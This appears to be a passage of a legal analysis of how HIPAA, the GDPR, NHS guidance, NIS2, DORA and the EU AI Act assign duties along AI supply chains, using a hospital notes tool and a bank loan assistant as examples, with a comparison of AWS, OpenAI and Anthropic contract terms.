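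A business associate's liability under HIPAA also no longer depends on a signed agreement. Jones Day's *HHS Releases Guidance on Direct Liability for Business Associates Under HIPAA* (2019) notes that a company can be a business associate without one, and Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud* applies the point to cloud companies that store patient data. If the vendor of the notes tool never signed with AWS, AWS would still have to secure the transcripts, and HHS could penalise it if it failed. HHS could also penalise the vendor. Its list of violations for which business associates are directly liable, reproduced in the National Law Review, includes failing to sign agreements with subcontractors and failing to act on a subcontractor's material breach.

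### What HIPAA does not give the hospital

HIPAA gives the hospital no right to inspect either company. The law firm Hunton, summarising HHS's guidance on cloud computing, reports that the rules do not require cloud companies to allow audits or even to provide security documents, although a contract may. The compulsory terms of a business associate agreement require the vendor to open its records to HHS, but not to the hospital. They also do not require the vendor to name its subcontractors or to ask before adding one, so a hospital that signs a minimal agreement may never learn that AWS holds its transcripts.

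HHS said in *Is a covered entity liable for, or required to monitor, the actions*, an answer archived in 2009, that a hospital need not monitor how its business associates protect privacy and is not liable for what they do. But if the hospital discovers a material breach, it must get the vendor to fix the problem or, failing that, end the contract where feasible. The vendor has the same duty towards AWS. The law firm Holland & Hart quotes HHS as treating "substantial and credible evidence" of a violation as knowledge, so a hospital can't safely ignore a convincing report of a leak.

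The answer on liability is now too reassuring, because a hospital is liable under section 160.402(c)(1) for a business associate that acts as its agent, as an article on LexBlog notes. Whether a vendor is an agent depends largely on how much control the hospital has over the vendor's work. A hospital that reserves the right to direct the vendor day by day gains influence over the service but also makes HHS more likely to hold it responsible for the vendor's mistakes.

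HIPAA also gives the hospital no claim of its own against AWS. HHS can fine AWS for a leak, but the hospital will normally have to claim its losses from the vendor, under their contract. HIPAA's rules protect the data but don't guarantee the quality of the note. If a new model version starts leaving allergies out of its summaries, the hospital's governing body has to deal with it under the conditions of participation, but HIPAA will do little to help it get an explanation from the developer.

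### The Security Rule changes still pending

A proposal that HHS published in January 2025 would newly require hospitals to obtain written verification, at least once a year, that each business associate has the required technical safeguards in place. An expert's analysis would have to support the verification. Business associates would have to obtain the same from their subcontractors. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* describes other changes, including an end to the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures. An organisation can currently replace an addressable measure with an alternative if it documents why.

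The proposed HIPAA Security Rule changes are not in force. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government's 2026 regulatory agenda lists the proposal as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) gives the previous target as May 2026 and notes that such dates are only projections. Clark Hill suggests that HHS may be considering a narrower version. A hospital that wants yearly verification from its vendor and AWS therefore has to negotiate for it, and could reasonably start from the proposal's wording.

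### The same obligations at every level under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls the hospital or bank a "controller", because it decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf, and the companies below it that also handle the data are sub-processors. The UK kept this scheme when it left the EU, and article 28 is the same in substance in both versions. Processors at every level have their own legal duties, including keeping the data secure, so the GDPR, like HIPAA, does not rely on contracts alone. But it gives the controller much more control than HIPAA does over who joins the chain.

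Article 28(2) of the GDPR forbids the vendor to engage a sub-processor without the controller's written authorisation. If the authorisation is specific, the controller approves each company by name. If it is general, the vendor may add or replace sub-processors but must tell the controller first, so that it can object. The GDPR doesn't specify what happens after an objection. A vendor with hundreds of customers is unlikely to keep its old model host for one hospital, so the hospital may have to leave the vendor.

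Under Article 28(3) of the GDPR, the contract between controller and processor must require the vendor to follow the controller's documented instructions, secure the data, help the controller comply, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. If a vendor uses the same contract in Europe and the US, the required instructions could also make it a US hospital's agent, because they are a form of control over the vendor.

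Article 28(4) then requires the vendor to impose the "same data protection obligations" on each sub-processor. If a sub-processor fails to meet them, the vendor remains fully liable to the controller. For the loan assistant, the vendor binds the developer, and the developer binds the cloud company. The article does not specify who may use the audit right further down the chain. "The same" obligation could mean that the developer must let the bank audit it, or only that it must let the vendor, its own customer, do so. A bank that wants to audit the developer itself should write that right into the contract.

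### How far the controller must check

National data protection authorities largely agreed on what these duties were, but Denmark's authority asked how much a controller must do to verify that they are met. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings those authorities together, answered in October 2024 with *Opinion 22/2024*. The board concluded that controllers should have the identity of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, whatever the risk. This includes a name, an address, a contact person and a description of the work. The vendor should supply this information without being asked and keep it current.

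One reason to know the name of each company that receives personal data is that people can ask who has received theirs. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that they are generally entitled to the actual names. If a loan applicant asks the bank where her payslip went, "our software supplier and its partners" is not normally an adequate answer. The names also let the controller act quickly after a breach, or contact the next company down the chain if one in the middle becomes insolvent.

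This partly fills the gap that the Commission left when it removed article 5 from the DORA subcontracting rules. A small bank whose vendor won't name its suppliers' suppliers can cite the GDPR instead, if those companies handle applicants' data. The opinion guides the authorities and is not legislation, but a vendor would be unwise to assume they will ignore it.

The board also expects controllers to verify that every company in the chain offers sufficient guarantees, with more checking where the risk is higher. It gives the use of "special categories" of data, which under the GDPR include health data, as an example of what can raise the risk. A controller can check using questionnaires, certificates, independent audit reports or its own inspections. It may rely on what the vendor tells it about the other companies, but must ask further questions if the information is incomplete or looks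 wrong. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *EDPB Opinion How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* calls these expectations "relatively high".

The requirements are lighter for the contracts themselves. The controller need not routinely collect the contracts between the vendor and its sub-processors, and those contracts need not repeat the wording of the controller's contract with the vendor, as long as the obligations are the same in substance. But the controller can demand copies, and the EU's standard clauses let the vendor redact business secrets from them. The board would expect a hospital to ask for the vendor's contract with AWS after a breach at AWS, for instance, or if AWS's published template appeared to fall short. It also wants controllers to check a sample of such contracts in their audits.

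In the board's view, contract clauses "cannot - by themselves - demonstrate" that the companies do what they promised. So the hospital must have some evidence of what AWS does with the transcripts, such as an assurance report, and must record its assessment of that evidence. The opinion does not bind UK authorities, but a UK hospital could use it as a guide to wording that the two systems share.

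### What NHS England asks of buyers

NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, has guidance on tools that draft notes from consultations. Under the third version, *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (July 2026), a hospital should assess the effect on patients' privacy, complete its own clinical safety case and check that the supplier has completed one. The contract should set service levels, such as 99.9% availability, and the hospital should monitor the tool's performance using data it collects independently of the manufacturer.

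On companies further down the chain, the guidance warns that a hospital may be unable to govern data protection policies in an externally hosted environment, and that the opacity of third-party AI makes a privacy assessment harder. Its main remedy is a clear contract with the supplier. *Due Diligence for Automated Tools* (2026), from Essex LMC, a committee representing family doctors, goes a little further by telling practices that they may also need documents from sub-processors and supplying a letter they can send to vendors.

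Two other NHS documents contain duties that a hospital clearly has to pass down the supply chain. NHS England's *Your suppliers and contracts* calls for the "same or higher requirements" on any sub-processor, and for the controller's written agreement before the supplier adds one. The rule on agreement is stricter than the GDPR, which also permits general authorisation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells hospitals to give the supplier clear instructions on storage and retention, and to ensure that it does not use patient data for purposes beyond the patient's care. Once the note is in the patient's record, the supplier should delete copies held elsewhere. A vendor that accepted this instruction and then upgraded to Fable 5.2 without an exemption would be unable to make AWS delete its copies for up to 30 days.

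NHS England makes the most demanding request in a letter to hospital chief executives, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026). It asks boards to make sure their contracts let them monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes in functionality, "including at AI model update milestones". The vendor can meet such terms only if it knows when the model changes, which depends on its contract with AWS or the developer.

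An update can also affect whether the tool is a medical device, which brings further legal duties for its manufacturer. The letter, which the UK's medicines and devices regulator co-signed, says that some products intended solely to transcribe and summarise for a clinician's review are not devices. The guidance of the same date still says that summarisation by generative AI would probably make a product a device. The letter reflects the regulator's new position and is the safer guide, but a tool that starts suggesting diagnoses is a device. Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* points out that this applies even if the label calls the product purely administrative.

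A hospital buying ambient voice technology has to decide for itself whether the supplier's evidence is good enough. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* lists 30 suppliers and their evidence, but NHS England checks only that the submissions are complete. According to the guidance, liability may fall back on the hospital if the supplier doesn't accept it or lacks the cover to pay.

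### NIS2 looks one supplier down

The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, also covers most medium-sized and large hospitals. Article 21 requires them to manage security in their relationships with "direct suppliers or service providers", taking into account each one's vulnerabilities and the quality of its security practices. The details vary by country because each member state puts the directive into its own law. For the notes tool, the direct supplier is the vendor. Article 21 doesn't expressly require the hospital to assess AWS separately, but the hospital can hardly judge the vendor's security without asking where the model runs.

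NIS2 covers cloud companies, so AWS has to manage its own security and that of its direct suppliers. The gap is likely to be at the vendor between AWS and the hospital. A vendor with twenty employees will often be too small for NIS2 to cover, so the hospital has to require it by contract to check AWS. It is unclear whether a developer that sells access to its own model counts as a cloud company. EU banks follow DORA instead of NIS2 on these matters. England has separate, older regulations, which NHS England's guidance says may extend to note-taking tools.

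### Which method carries a duty further

HIPAA and the GDPR bind every company that handles the data, while DORA's contract terms and NIS2's duty on hospitals bind the institution, which must then bind its suppliers by contract. The difference matters most when a contract is missing. If the notes tool's vendor never signed with AWS, AWS would still have to protect the transcripts under HIPAA or the GDPR. But the bank has no right to audit the loan assistant's developer unless the developer has agreed to it. For data security, a law that binds everyone covers more companies, and it applies even when the vendor is careless.

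Regulating sub-processors directly does less for an institution that wants to check on a sub-processor itself. HIPAA lets HHS investigate AWS, but the hospital can't require HHS to share what it finds or to act before the next leak. Contracts can give an institution its own access, with notice periods and reports that suit its needs, if each company agrees. The GDPR combines the two methods most successfully. It binds the sub-processor by law and also requires the vendor to name its sub-processors, pass down obligations and produce the contracts. Even then, a hospital has to persuade someone at AWS to answer its questions.

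Neither data law helps much with a company that supplies the model but never receives the data. When AWS hosts Claude, Anthropic is neither a business associate nor a sub-processor for the notes tool. But Anthropic still decides when to retire a model and what conditions to attach to its replacement. If the hospital wants warning of those decisions, as NHS England says it should, the vendor has to get it through its agreement with AWS or its licence from Anthropic.

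## What the EU AI Act assigns by law and what it leaves to contract

The EU AI Act applies to model developers even when they never receive patients' or applicants' data. It is mainly a product safety law, so its duties depend on what a company supplies and what the product is for. Article 2 covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

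A company is a provider under the Act if it develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Anyone who uses an AI system professionally is a deployer. So the loan assistant's vendor is the provider of the assistant, the developer of the model inside it is the provider of that model, and the bank is a deployer. An EU hospital that buys the notes tool is also a deployer. AWS hosts the notes tool's model but did not develop it, so it fits neither category well. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) describes platforms that host many models as influential intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

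### Whether the two tools are high-risk

Most of the duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating the creditworthiness of individuals. A loan assistant that rated applicants or advised whether they could afford the loan would clearly qualify.

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that a person will make. When the bank's assistant checks whether an applicant has uploaded three payslips, it is surely performing a narrow procedural task. The summary it writes is harder to classify, because the exemption never covers profiling, which EU data protection law defines as the automated evaluation of personal aspects such as someone's economic situation. Copying income figures from a payslip is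 probably not an evaluation, but writing "income appears unstable" probably is, and a language model may well write such a sentence when asked only to summarise.

The vendor, as provider, decides whether the exemption applies. It must document its reasons before it sells the system and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and shortened the database entry, but kept both duties. Authorities can demand the vendor's assessment, but the bank has no such right, so it should ask for a copy in the contract. Because a summary can easily become an evaluation, the bank would do well to plan for the system being classed as high-risk.

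The notes tool could also be high-risk by another route. Under article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if certain EU safety laws, including medical device law, cover it as a product or as a safety component of one, and require an independent body to assess that product. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into a class of medical device that needs such an assessment. A tool that only turns a conversation into a draft note may not be a medical device, in which case it isn't high-risk by this route either. The Omnibus adds that AI used solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. This exclusion will not help a vendor whose tool is itself a medical device, since article 6(1) also covers products.

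If the notes tool is not high-risk, the Act gives the hospital almost nothing it could use against the vendor or the vendor's suppliers, so the hospital depends on data protection law and its contract.

### What the vendor and the institution must do

For a high-risk loan assistant, the vendor has the longest list of duties, set out in article 16. It must manage risks throughout the product's life, govern the data it uses, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, achieve suitable accuracy and security, write instructions for the bank and run a quality management system. Before selling the assistant, it must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the product meets the requirements. For a credit tool, the vendor does this without an independent body. After the sale, it must monitor the assistant's performance and report serious incidents.

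A vendor that did not train the model cannot meet all of these duties alone. For example, it may not know why a new version reads handwritten payslips less accurately than the old one. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) identifies risk management, data governance, accuracy, logging, monitoring and incident reporting as duties for which a vendor may need information from its suppliers.

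Article 26 gives the bank a shorter list of duties. The bank must follow the vendor's instructions, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the assistant, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant. It must tell staff before it introduces the assistant at work, and tell applicants that the assistant helps to decide on their loans. If the bank has reason to think that the assistant presents a risk, it must inform the vendor and the authorities and stop using it. Under article 86, a refused applicant can also ask the bank to explain the assistant's role in the decision, which the bank can do only if the vendor has explained how the assistant contributes.

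Article 26 makes two allowances for financial institutions. A bank that complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law is treated as meeting the duty to monitor the system, and it may keep the system's logs with the records those rules already require. The bank must still follow the provider's instructions, train reviewers and inform applicants.

A deployer must keep logs for at least six months, but only those it controls, and article 19 limits the vendor's duty in the same way. If the only record of which model version answered a request is on the developer's servers, the Act may not require either the deployer or the vendor to keep it, so the contracts need to name a company that will.

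Before it first uses the assistant, the bank must also assess the impact on people's fundamental rights. Article 27 imposes this duty on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the assistant, whom it will affect, what harm is likely, who will oversee it and how people can complain, and then notify the authority of the result. It has to draw on the vendor's instructions to describe the likely harms, so if those are vague, the assessment will be too. The Omnibus lets the bank refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating it. A hospital doesn't need this assessment for the notes tool, even if it is a high-risk medical device, because article 27 covers only the uses in Annex III.

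### What the model developer must document

The developer's main duty towards the vendor applies whether or not the vendor's product is high-risk. Under article 53(1)(b), the provider of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation, keep it current and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must enable those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.

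Annex XII sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, the tools needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data.

The notes tool's vendor can therefore expect this documentation from Anthropic even though it buys Claude through AWS, because the duty comes from the law and does not depend on a flow-down clause. But Annex XII does not require a developer to measure how often its model misreads a payslip or drops an allergy from a clinical note, or to warn anyone before it retires a version.

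A vendor may get more information by asking the model's developer. Developers can sign the European Commission's (2025) Code of Practice to help show compliance. Those who sign agree to answer a vendor's further questions, normally within 14 days, if the vendor needs the answers to comply with the Act. The code reserves other information for authorities, which may request only what is strictly necessary, for example to check a high-risk system built on another company's model. The authorities must keep this information confidential, so the bank will not learn it from them.

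Article 53(2) exempts models released under a free and open-source licence from the duty to provide documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. If the vendor built the assistant on a Qwen model that met these conditions, Alibaba would not owe the vendor any documentation, and the vendor would have to work from whatever Alibaba chose to publish.

### How a bank or hospital becomes the provider

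A deployer can unintentionally take on all of the vendor's duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, lists three circumstances in which this happens.

In one of the three circumstances, a bank becomes the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk assistant that is already on the market. The parties may agree to allocate the provider's obligations differently, so a bank that wants to use its own branding should have the vendor accept those obligations in writing. The Act makes no such exception for the other two circumstances.

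The second is a substantial modification, meaning a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. Its HR department then feeds in attendance and performance data to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, but is less sure about a retailer that only adjusts scoring weights through the vendor's settings. By the same reasoning, a bank would probably become the loan assistant's provider if it connected the assistant to customers' spending records and used it to predict missed payments. It probably would not become the provider just by using the vendor's settings to change which documents count as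 missing.

The answer depends heavily on what the vendor foresaw. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment, which determines who has to repeat it later. The bank should ask which changes the assessment covers and attach the list to the contract. The vendor has the same problem with the underlying model, since replacing it with a newer version may be a substantial modification of the vendor's own product. If the developer retires the old version at short notice, the vendor may have to reassess the assistant in a hurry.

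Some risks arise even when nobody has substantially modified a system. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery. The scores go to a second system that advises on anaesthesia and a third that raises alarms on the ward. A routine update improves the scores for elderly patients, but the later systems were tested on the old scores and may now perform worse. The hospital is the party most likely to have contracts with all the vendors, so it should require each of them to announce updates early enough for the others to test.

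The third circumstance is a change of purpose that makes an ordinary system high-risk. The bank's general drafting tool could become high-risk if loan officers used it on applicants' bank statements. Schnurr finds it unclear whether an employer becomes a provider when its HR staff rank candidates by hand but use a general assistant to summarise CVs and compare skills. He warns that a low threshold would turn a great many deployers into providers. The law is even harder to apply to AI agents, which may take up a high-risk task that nobody assigned to them. A rule against putting applicants' documents into the drafting tool therefore protects the bank under the AI Act and keeps the tool's DORA classification accurate.

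A vendor could also use this provision to shift its duties to the bank. The intended purpose is what the provider states in its instructions and sales material. Suppose the vendor markets the assistant as a document summariser and tells customers not to use it to assess creditworthiness. A bank that uses it for that anyway may become the provider, responsible for the conformity assessment of a product whose workings it cannot see. Before signing, the bank should check that the vendor's instructions describe the bank's planned use.

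Fine-tuning a model, or training a finished model further on new data, can make a company the provider of that model. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission assumes this when the extra training uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. A vendor that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand loan files will use far less than that. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that even above the threshold, the company's duties as model provider cover only its modification.

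### What the original provider then owes

When a bank becomes the provider in one of these ways, the vendor stops being the provider of that specific system but must cooperate closely with the bank. Article 25(2) has always required the vendor to supply necessary information and reasonable technical access. The Omnibus now specifies that, where relevant, the vendor must supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation.

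The vendor owes none of this if it has clearly specified that customers are not to turn its product into a high-risk system. The "document summariser" vendor has done so. The bank would have all the duties of a provider but no statutory right to help with them, so it would have to secure any help by contract.

### The written agreement with the model's supplier

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies something used in it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the loan assistant, the vendor and the developer have to make this agreement, and the bank is not a party to it.

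The original wording mentioned "tools, services, components, or processes" but not models, so developers could argue that it did not cover them. In March 2026, the news service MLex reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the duty to developers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text adds "AI model" to the list and makes breaches of article 25(2) and (4) punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since the article covers models that are "used or integrated" in a high-risk system, it applies even though the loan assistant's model stays on the developer's servers.

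It is less clear who must sign an agreement when a cloud company hosts the model. If the notes tool were high-risk, AWS would be supplying a service used in it, so the vendor would need an agreement with AWS. Schnurr observes that the article, read literally, would also require the vendor to have agreements with companies further up the chain that it has never dealt with and may not be able to identify. He proposes that the duty follow existing contracts, with each supplier using back-to-back terms to collect what it needs from its own suppliers. The article largely does not address these contracts between suppliers, and he asks for guidance on them.

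This is sensible for long chains, but Schnurr goes too far by applying the duty only to suppliers whose contract with the vendor concerns the high-risk system in question. A developer that sells access to thousands of vendors on standard online terms has a contract with each, but hardly any of those contracts concern a particular product. The condition could therefore exempt most developers from a duty that legislators had just extended to them by name. The paper's series had support or input from companies including Microsoft, which hosts other developers' models, although Schnurr alone is responsible for the argument. A vendor using Claude on Bedrock has accepted Anthropic's licence terms as well as AWS's, so it can reasonably approach both companies.

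A company that only hosts a model is also less likely to be fined. The new penalty refers to "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, deployers, importers, distributors and a few others. A developer is a provider of its model, but a host may be none of these.

Open-source suppliers are exempt from the agreement unless they supply a general-purpose model. If Alibaba gives away a Qwen model, article 53(2) may excuse it from giving the vendor documentation, but it may still have to agree in writing how it will help. Its public licence doesn't include any assistance, so it is hard to see how a vendor that downloaded the model for a high-risk product could comply. A vendor that bought the same model through AWS could at least ask AWS to sign.

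Schnurr argues that each of the vendor's requests for information under the agreement must relate to a specific obligation, and that the vendor can ask for more about a component the more that component affects the system's risks. In the loan assistant, the language model that writes the summary affects those risks a great deal, so the agreement could sensibly cover test results on financial documents, known failures, advance access to new versions, a record of which version answered each request, and a contact for incidents. Schnurr suggests publishing general information and sharing sensitive performance data under confidentiality agreements. An independent third party could check material too secret to hand over. A large developer will probably put its promises into a standard addendum, which can satisfy the article if the content is adequate.

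### When the developer's terms forbid high-risk uses

The opt-out in article 25(2) protects the original provider of an AI *system*, such as a general chat assistant that someone turns into a credit tool. Article 25(4), which covers suppliers of models and components, has no opt-out. The legislators rewrote the two provisions together in 2026 and kept the opt-out only in article 25(2), which suggests that the difference is deliberate.

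Schnurr nevertheless thinks suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk uses in their terms, since the Act would otherwise impose duties on companies that never sought that business. The exclusion would not protect a developer that advertised its model to lenders, or that knew of the use and accepted it. DATUREX's *Recital 85* offers some support for the opposite view. Under that recital, providers of general-purpose systems should cooperate closely whether or not others may use their systems for high-risk purposes, "unless provided otherwise".

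On either reading, a vendor that builds the loan assistant on a model whose terms forbid credit decisions breaks its contract with the developer and still has all the duties of a provider. The developer may be entitled to cut off the vendor's access, and if it did, the bank would lose the assistant. Even a valid claim to the developer's help is worth little if the developer can lawfully end the service. The bank should have the vendor confirm before signing that the developer's terms allow the use, and promise to report any change to those terms.

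### No statutory right to audit the developer

The Act creates several flows of information, but few of them reach the bank.

| What the Act requires | Who owes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (article 13) | Application vendor | The bank |
| Model documentation (article 53) | Model developer | The vendor, with a fuller version for authorities on request |
| Agreed information, access and assistance (article 25(4)) | Model developer or model host | The vendor |
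| Cooperation after a change of provider (article 25(2)) | The original provider | The new provider, which may be the bank |

As a deployer, the bank is entitled to instructions from the vendor but to nothing from the developer. No article of the Act lets it visit the developer, examine the developer's records or test the model there. The vendor gets "technical access" to comply with the Act, which is narrower than a right to inspect. The audit rights that DORA requires must therefore come entirely from contracts, and a developer that has met every duty in the AI Act can still refuse to grant them.

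If a bank became the provider, the suppliers would have to make the article 25(4) agreement with it, which would make it easier for the bank to get their documents. But the bank would also have to carry out the conformity assessment and run the quality management system, which is a lot of work for that benefit. It would do better to require the vendor, by contract, to pass on what the vendor learns from the developer. The vendor would then have to make sure its confidentiality terms with the developer allow this.

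### When the duties start to apply

The Omnibus postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay covers Articles 25, 26 and 27, so the Act does not yet require any vendor to have a written agreement with its developer. Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to document models they released before it applied. The National Law Review warns organisations against treating the Omnibus as a general pause.

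If the vendor puts the loan assistant on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only once the vendor makes significant changes to the design. Later sales of the unchanged product are also exempt, even to new customers. The Act does not specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change, though most vendors will eventually have to do so. A bank that signs in 2027 should require the vendor to meet the high-risk requirements from a fixed date, even if the product is still exempt. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

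Medical devices may get further relief. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may then limit duties in articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. That range includes the written agreement in article 25(4), so a hospital should not assume when drafting its contract that the agreement will be compulsory.

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Companies that follow these standards are presumed to comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one of the standards, on quality management.

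Guidance on article 25 is late as well. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on it, and the Omnibus extended that requirement to article 26. A Commission notice, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification, and a template for the fundamental rights assessment. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reported in December 2025 that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, would develop several sets of guidelines in 2026. Schnurr still described them as forthcoming in June 2026. The article 25 guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December, though a bank should check before drafting.

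The same appears to be true of the model contract terms that article 25(4) lets the AI Office recommend. They would be voluntary, and the Office has no duty to write them. If it does, it must consider the contractual requirements of particular sectors, which for banks would include DORA's. The Omnibus added AI models to the duty but not to the provision on model terms, which still refers only to suppliers of "tools, services, components or processes". Apart from the Commission's clauses for public bodies that buy AI, vendors can consult private templates such as the SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024). These predate the Omnibus, so a vendor should check any borrowed terms against the amended article.

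## Reading what hosts and developers will accept

Hosts and developers have usually written their terms before a bank or hospital asks for anything. An application vendor accepts their standard contracts when it opens accounts with them, and those contracts limit what it can safely promise its own customers. Most of them are public, so an institution can read them before it negotiates.

### Finding the whole contract

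The document called "terms" is only part of the contract, and a reader who stops there can miss a clause that overrides it. If the loan assistant's vendor buys Claude directly, it accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which incorporate a data processing addendum, a usage policy, a list of supported countries and service-specific terms. The addendum overrides the main terms where they conflict. At OpenAI and AWS, the service terms override the main agreement.

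A vendor using Claude on Bedrock also has to read Anthropic's licence terms, and Anthropic (2024) wrote similar terms for customers on Google's Vertex AI.

It also matters which version of the terms applies, because hosts and developers can change them. Anthropic can put new commercial terms into effect 30 days after posting them. Under the customer agreement that AWS (2026) updated in June, changes normally take effect as soon as AWS posts them, and the customer is responsible for checking the website. The bank's contract with its vendor may run for three years, so the bank should require the vendor to monitor terms further down the supply chain and report any changes that affect the bank.

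Banks send questionnaires to their vendors, and a vendor may forward one to its host. The answers can be useful evidence, but they are not contract terms. AWS's agreement expressly excludes any extra terms that a customer submits in an order, a request for information or a questionnaire. Anthropic accepts other amendments to its terms only in writing signed by both sides.

### The standard terms side by side

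The table compares three suppliers' standard terms. The AWS entries come from its customer agreement and its page for financial customers, *Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)*. Anthropic's terms on audit, security and subprocessors are in its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025). The OpenAI entries on audit and subprocessors come from its data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, and the restriction on medical use comes from its *Service terms* (2026). The other OpenAI entries come from its services agreement of May 2025. According to ConductAtlas, that agreement was updated on 1 January 2026, so a vendor should check those entries against the current version.

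| | AWS | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Independent auditors' reports to download | At most one inspection a year, at the customer's expense and where data protection law requires it; OpenAI may offer a summary of audit reports instead if the law allows | Independent auditors' reports, and an audit at the customer's expense, normally no more than once a year |
| Security commitments | "Reasonable and appropriate" measures to help customers secure their content | A list of measures; the customer may leave if OpenAI materially weakens them | A list of measures, which Anthropic may change but not materially weaken |
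| New subcontractors that handle personal data | Not covered in the customer agreement | Notice, with 30 days to object | Reasonable advance notice, with 15 days to object |
| Service levels | For certain services; 90 days' notice of adverse changes | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | No commitment; the service is "as available" |
| Liability cap | 12 months' payments for the service concerned | 12 months' payments | 12 months' fees |
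| Output | No warranty that services are free of errors | The customer alone must judge accuracy | The customer must judge suitability and warn users to check facts |
| Restrictions on use | No resale; the customer answers for its end users | Must follow OpenAI's policies; not intended for diagnosis or treatment | Must follow the usage policy; no competing products, and no resale without approval |

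Customers can easily miss notice of a new subcontractor, because OpenAI may announce one in a blog post and emails only those who have subscribed to its list. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) gave 15 days' advance notice. The current version gives customers longer to object, but doesn't expressly require notice a set number of days before the change. If OpenAI cannot resolve an objection, either side may terminate the affected services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the period after termination. Anthropic's addendum only commits the two sides to seek a solution in good faith, although the main terms let a customer leave at any time. If the bank's contract gives it 30 days to consider a new subcontractor, but its vendor has only 15 days to send Anthropic an objection, the vendor's deadline will pass before the bank has to answer.

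Anthropic requires the loan assistant's vendor to warn its users not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them independently. The vendor must therefore tell loan officers to check the income figure, even though the product is meant to save them from reading every payslip.

### Testing the terms against DORA

Anthropic's standard terms meet some of DORA's flow-down duties on reporting, contingency planning and security better than others.

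Security is the easiest duty to pass down. Anthropic commits to named encryption standards, multi-factor authentication and yearly penetration tests by outside specialists, and gives customers a summary of the latest test on request. OpenAI (2024) published a similar list, and its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* names SOC 2 Type 2 (an auditor's report on security controls) and several international security certifications. A bank could reasonably decide that either list is good enough, but it has to make that assessment itself.

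For contingency planning, the rules call for both a continuity plan and a service level. Anthropic's security schedule includes a continuity plan that Anthropic tests annually, but the main terms offer no service level. For reporting, the vendor receives auditors' reports and notice of data breaches, but no regular account of how the model is performing.

The audit clause falls short of what DORA requires. It lets the vendor, as Anthropic's customer, or an auditor the vendor chooses examine Anthropic's controls and compliance with the data processing addendum. In its lending, the bank is also concerned about outages and poor performance, which the addendum hardly covers. The vendor and Anthropic must agree on the audit's date, scope and duration. The vendor can audit again within a year only if there are signs of non-compliance or a regulator demands it, and "regulator" here most naturally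 means a data protection regulator, not a banking supervisor. The vendor may use the results only to confirm compliance with the addendum or to meet its own regulatory audit requirements, so it has no obvious right to use them to meet the bank's.

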